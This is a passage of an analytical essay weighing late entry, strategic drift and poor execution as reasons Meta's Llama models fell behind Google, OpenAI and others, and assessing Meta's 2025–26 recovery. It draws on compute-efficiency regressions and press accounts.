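12 × 4 / 8.4 ≈ 5.7 points a year

That is almost exactly the 6 points a year that Epoch AI found for models without reasoning training. Meta had kept up the old pace while its competitors moved to a faster one. But this doesn't explain the gap, since Meta could have adopted the methods that made the others faster. Siegler thought Zuckerberg's answer was a way to avoid admitting that Llama 4 was a mess.

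### Google's stumble and recovery

Google resembles Meta more closely than any start-up does. It also depends on advertising, had a famous research laboratory long before ChatGPT, and seemed to have wasted its lead. Its researchers had invented the transformer, yet ChatGPT alarmed its managers so much that they declared a "Code Red", according to Bouchard's *How Google Went From AI Joke to OpenAI’s Biggest Problem* (2026). Google's chatbot, Bard, got a fact about the James Webb Space Telescope wrong in its first public demonstration, and the parent company's shares fell by 7.7% in a day. Google still launched Bard in March 2023, which NDTV's *Google's AI Comeback* calls hasty. Bloomberg's *Google, the Sleeping Giant in Global AI Race, Now ‘Fully Awake’* (2025) reports that analysts, a Google engineer and a former chief executive said over the next three years that the company was behind.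 This criticism had mostly stopped by November 2025, when Gemini 3 won praise for its reasoning and coding.

Google probably recovered partly because it reorganised earlier. It merged its two AI laboratories in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release. Meta didn't put its research and main models under one full-time AI leader until 26 months after that merger. Senior people at Google also got involved in the technical work. Demis Hassabis told Fortune (2026) that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had been "in the weeds, programming" on projects such as Gemini. CMSWire attributes the recovery to the chief executive's intense focus on AI, Google's older investments in technology and some luck.

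Those older investments weaken the case for using Google as proof that Meta executed badly. Google had trained PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, before ChatGPT came out, and had been making its own AI chips for years. It had therefore committed to large language models earlier than Meta, so its recovery fits the late-entry explanation. But this head start no longer mattered much by July 2024, because Llama 3.1 was close to the best models on the market, and Google pulled far ahead of Meta only after that.

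Google's history also shows the risk of judging a laboratory by its latest model. Gary Rivlin, who wrote a book about the AI industry, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in May that he would bet on Google as the biggest winner, but wouldn't have a year and a half earlier. By September, Google had dropped to seventh in the Artificial Analysis ranking, and by the end of October it was first. According to Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* (2026), public opinion often swings toward whichever company has just released a flashy model. Meta's poor position after Llama 4 lasted a year, so it was more than a swing of this kind.

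### Did Meta get less out of its computing power?

If Meta executed badly, its models should be worse than other companies' models that used the same amount of training compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, provide the best available test. They collected MMLU-Pro scores and training compute for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted an equation of this form:

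ln(y / (1 − y)) = a + b × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is a model's score, corrected for guessing, and C is its training compute. The period term captures progress shared by the whole field. The developer term shows how much better or worse a company's models are than expected from their compute and date, and the remainder covers anything specific to one model.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. If so, a company with as many chips as Meta should have been at or near the top. But they also found large differences between developers. In their analysis of 61 large models from major developers, Meta has the lowest developer term of the nine companies listed, at 2.03. Alibaba's Qwen models have 2.08, DeepSeek 2.43 and OpenAI 2.73. With b at 0.467, the difference between OpenAI and Meta is equivalent to multiplying compute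 by:

10^((2.73 − 2.03) / 0.467) ≈ 31

Meta would have needed about 31 times as much compute as OpenAI, and about seven times as much as DeepSeek, to get the same score. The data end a month before Llama 4, so these figures describe Meta's earlier models, which people admired.

The figure of 31 is very uncertain. If the errors in the two terms are independent, reducing the difference between them by one standard error lowers the figure to between 4 and 5, and reducing it by two eliminates the gap. OpenAI doesn't publish its training compute, so Mertens and colleagues used an outsider's rough estimates. The companies' order also depends on which models Mertens and colleagues include. Across all 809, DeepSeek's term is lower than Meta's.

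Meta's low score may also reflect a deliberate choice. Since the first LLaMA, Meta had trained small models for much longer than was efficient, to make them cheap to run. The smallest Llama 3 model took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train, compared with 8.4 × 10²³ for the largest Llama 2 model, and Zuckerberg said it was nearly as good. Under the equation, the extra training is inefficiency, so by this measure Meta had made no progress in nine months, even though the newer model had only about a ninth as many parameters, as Meta intended.

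Mertens and colleagues also found that one company can train two models whose efficiency differs by a factor of more than 40. Good laboratories therefore produce some bad models, and one family's disappointing score is weak evidence that its makers were incompetent. The case against the Llama 4 team is stronger because it doesn't rest only on scores. Meta advertised a very long context window for models that could not follow a long story, and it chose to use a different version of Maverick for the leaderboard than the one it released.

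### The best case for late entry

In a more careful version of the late-entry explanation, entry means committing to a particular technology rather than founding FAIR. Meta committed late to several technologies.

| Step | A leading rival | Meta | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised AI chips as the main hardware | Google, 2015 | Large GPU orders, 2022 | About 7 years |
| A text generator of GPT-3's size | GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B, May 2022 | 24 months |
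| A general assistant for the public | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Meta AI, September 2023 | 10 months |
| A model at GPT-4's level | GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 16 months |
| A general reasoning model | o1-preview, September 2024 | Muse Spark, April 2026 | 19 months |

These delays could add up, because a laboratory that has trained several large models has cleaner data, better software for recovering from faults, and a good idea of which warning signs matter. A late chip order also delays the experiments that would have taught engineers how to use the chips. On this view, Meta seemed to have caught up with Llama 3.1, but OpenAI had already moved on to reinforcement learning, where Meta was again a beginner.

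The counterargument is that Meta chose most of these delays. It could have bought GPUs earlier, or given language models some of the computing power that went to advertisements, feeds and short videos. Attributing the gap to late entry therefore doesn't explain why Meta was late.

Reasoning models are the clearest evidence that a late start doesn't fully explain the gap. When OpenAI released o1-preview, none of its competitors had a comparable product. Google released an experimental reasoning model three months later, DeepSeek released R1 after four months, and xAI and Anthropic followed after five. Meta took 19 months to release a general reasoning model. Some of the others had probably begun work before o1-preview came out, but Meta could have too, since it had tried reinforcement learning for Llama 3.1 and preferred a simpler method. A late start can explain why Meta didn't release a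 reasoning model before OpenAI did, but not why it took nearly four times as long as xAI and Anthropic.

Being early didn't always help Meta either. *OpenAI's admirable pace of iterations*, from the investor newsletter MBI Deep Dives, points out that Galactica came out before ChatGPT and that Meta launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos, shortly before OpenAI's more popular Sora app. It argues that OpenAI stood out by improving its products quickly, and that Meta should have kept Galactica online. These were failures of products more than of models, so they are stronger evidence that Meta misjudged what people wanted than that it was bad at training models.

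A reasonable decision can still leave a company behind. In 2021, better recommendations earned Meta money immediately, and nobody knew that a chatbot would reach 100 million users within two months of its release. If Meta reasonably prioritized recommendations and lost time on language models as a result, its late start was a consequence of its strategy and not a sign of incompetence.

### The best case for strategic drift

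Meta didn't need the best language model the way OpenAI and Anthropic did. Patel and colleagues call its approach before 2025 "AI Incrementalism", using AI to improve products that already make money. They say this worked very well, partly because it helped Meta recover from Apple's limits on tracking. Meta told investors in early 2025 that most of its capital spending was still "supporting the core" business, while OpenAI had no older business to support.

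Meta's leaders also had unusual aims for their models. Weeks after Llama 4 came out, Zuckerberg said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that many benchmarks were "quite easily gameable" and that Meta would "index primarily on the products" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He had an obvious reason to play down benchmarks then, but Meta had been judging its models by their use in its apps since Llama 2, which is partly why Llama 2 was weak at programming.

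Investors encouraged this. Goldman (2025) reports in *Meta wants to speed its race to 'superintelligence'* that analysts thought shareholders mainly wanted products that kept people engaged and sold more advertisements, and saw superintelligent models as "just a means to that end". Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, still held a similar view in July 2026, when he told Kantrowitz that "the model itself isn't the value" and that Meta used models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in some of its internal development. In his view, a competitive model mainly gives Meta control over its own future and a stronger position in negotiations with suppliers. A model a few months behind the best would be adequate for these aims.

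Strategic drift explains a small gap much better than a large one, and Maverick was about 11 months behind. Behemoth was also plainly an attempt to reach the frontier. A company that had settled for adequate models wouldn't have trained one so large and expensive. Finally, Llama 4 Scout was bad at reading long texts, which Meta had specifically asked for. If strategic drift were the main problem, Scout should have been good at this and weak at whatever its makers had neglected.

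Google's success also weakens this explanation, because Patel and colleagues say Google followed the same incremental strategy as Meta. In July 2025 they wrote that both companies' language models had been somewhat disappointing. Four months later Google released Gemini 3 and was soon widely considered a leader, although it still had a search business to protect.

### Where strategy and execution overlap

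Meta made a strategic mistake when it gave most of its computing power to recommendations, and it executed badly when it failed to test Scout on long stories. The most important cause of Llama 4's problems may have been a failure of both strategy and execution.

The lack of exploratory research after Llama 3 was a failure of execution that Meta's strategy caused, so it makes little sense to ask which was more to blame. Bosworth told Kantrowitz that Meta hadn't noticed the problem, which "speaks to the fact that we weren't focused enough on it". An executive supervising several other projects is less likely to ask what the Llama team plans to do in 18 months.

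The same is true of the lack of a leader who could choose between competing research directions, which Patel and colleagues blame for part of Behemoth's failure. A stronger manager of the GenAI group might have settled the arguments, but Zuckerberg had put research and products under separate leaders.

Execution seems to explain Llama 4's problems better than strategy does, though this is guesswork. If Meta had kept its 2024 strategy but tested its designs properly, it would probably have released a sounder Llama 4, perhaps with a reasoning model a few months later. If it had kept the same team and procedures but declared AI the foundation of the company in January 2024, the team would have had more chips and more pressure, neither of which would have fixed its experiments. For 2021, strategy is the better explanation. The OPT team did what its managers asked and matched GPT-3 fairly well,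 so better engineering would only have given Meta a slightly better copy of an old model.

### The recovery as a natural experiment

Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) released Muse Spark about nine months after Zuckerberg announced the new division. Between April 2025 and April 2026, Meta's best score on Epoch AI's index rose by 22 points, while the frontier's rose by about 13. This sequence does not by itself show that the management changes caused Meta's models to improve.

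Zuckerberg and Wang encourage this reading. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) summarises the account they gave on a podcast hosted by Stripe co-founder John Collison. Soon after Llama 4's release, Zuckerberg phoned Wang for advice. Two days later Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place. Its first principle was that Meta needed a small number of very good people, and another was that the company should be willing to start from scratch. Zuckerberg, unhappy with Llama 4's trajectory, then gave him the job.

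But Meta changed far more than its management, and it made the changes together, so their effects are hard to separate. It gave the work to a smaller team, hired researchers from the leading laboratories, nearly doubled its capital spending, rebuilt its pretraining and finally trained a reasoning model, while Zuckerberg made AI his main concern. DeepSeek and others had also published detailed accounts of how to train reasoning models.

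The result is consistent with all three explanations. The hiring fits late entry, because Meta may have been buying the experience it had lacked. The new priorities fit strategic drift, and the smaller team with one leader fits bad execution.

DeepSeek's progress gives a rough idea of how much a laboratory could improve using public knowledge. Its V3 model had the same Epoch score as Meta's Maverick, and by December 2025 it had a model about as good as xAI's Grok 4 from that July. DeepSeek did this without changing its leadership or budget as Meta had. A competent laboratory could therefore improve a great deal in 2025 without spending as Zuckerberg did, and Meta might have recovered some of the lost ground under its old leaders. Meta may also have trained on the outputs of rivals' models. Platformer wrote in August 2026 that the legal protection Zuckerberg wanted for this practice would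 let Meta "draft off the innovations of the frontier labs". That comment concerns policy and doesn't show that Meta trained Muse Spark this way.

Computing power is the easiest change to discount, because Muse Spark was a small model and, by Meta's account, its new methods needed far less compute. More GPUs would still have let researchers run more experiments, which may have helped indirectly. Computing power mattered more for Muse Wonder, which Meta trained at its new data centre in Ohio.

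The speed of Meta's recovery, more than the recovery itself, counts against the simple late-entry explanation. The entrepreneur Bill Nguyen, interviewed for *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026), said that Meta had caught up "way faster than I thought. Like overnight". If a laboratory could become competitive only through years of accumulated practice, nine months would not have been enough. Meta could evidently buy much of what it lacked once Zuckerberg decided to, though the price was high enough to worry its chief financial officer, Susan Li. Wang recalled that she took him aside at the end of 2025 to warn him that if the model was bad, it would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

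The recovery may not last, which would weaken it as evidence for any explanation. By early December 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all moved well ahead of Meta's best widely available model. If Meta falls far behind again despite its new leaders, researchers and data centres, explanations based on its old organisation will look less convincing.

### What observers blame

Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist and early Facebook executive, told Axios in June 2026 that the company had "profoundly failed" in AI and "completely fumbled" its opportunity. His examples are mostly about strategy rather than execution. He thinks Facebook could have offered AI products to its enormous audience as soon as ChatGPT became popular, and could have become the main American champion of open-weight models. His comments are evidence of how large the opportunity looked, but not of why Meta missed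 it. When Axios asked how Meta fell behind, he declined to speculate about its decisions because he didn't know enough about the company's internal workings.

Siegler, a technology writer and former investor, emphasizes technique more. He called Llama 4 an "unmitigated disaster" and the leaderboard episode "a symptom, not the cause". He thought rivals had overtaken Meta by using mixture-of-experts models. That is accurate for 2025, but Meta had built one in 2021, so its problem was that it stopped developing the technique.

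Harry McCracken gives more weight to luck and purpose in his history of Meta's AI work, published in Fast Company in August 2026 and quoted at length by Siegler. He credits "a twist of fate", the leak of the first LLaMA, with helping to put Meta near the front for a time. He also reports that Meta's employees no longer share Zuckerberg's sense of mission. An unnamed member of MSL said that colleagues regarded "personal superintelligence" as a slogan rather than a plan for useful products, and a Silicon Valley insider called the expensive recruits "mercenaries". These complaints may be fair, but Meta released Muse Wonder only two months later, so a shared mission apparently wasn't necessary for building a model close to the frontier.

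SemiAnalysis blames both strategy and execution. Its explanation is the most complete from outside Meta, and it allows for different causes at different times. Platformer's *Meta looks for an AI reset*, from June 2025, described the problem more simply as the need for a new AI strategy. But Meta had already announced a new direction several times, and one of them produced Llama 4.

At a conference in Paris in July 2026, LeCun repeated his argument that language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). If he is right, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have made the same mistake as Meta, and Meta made its own mistake worse by abandoning his research to catch up with them.
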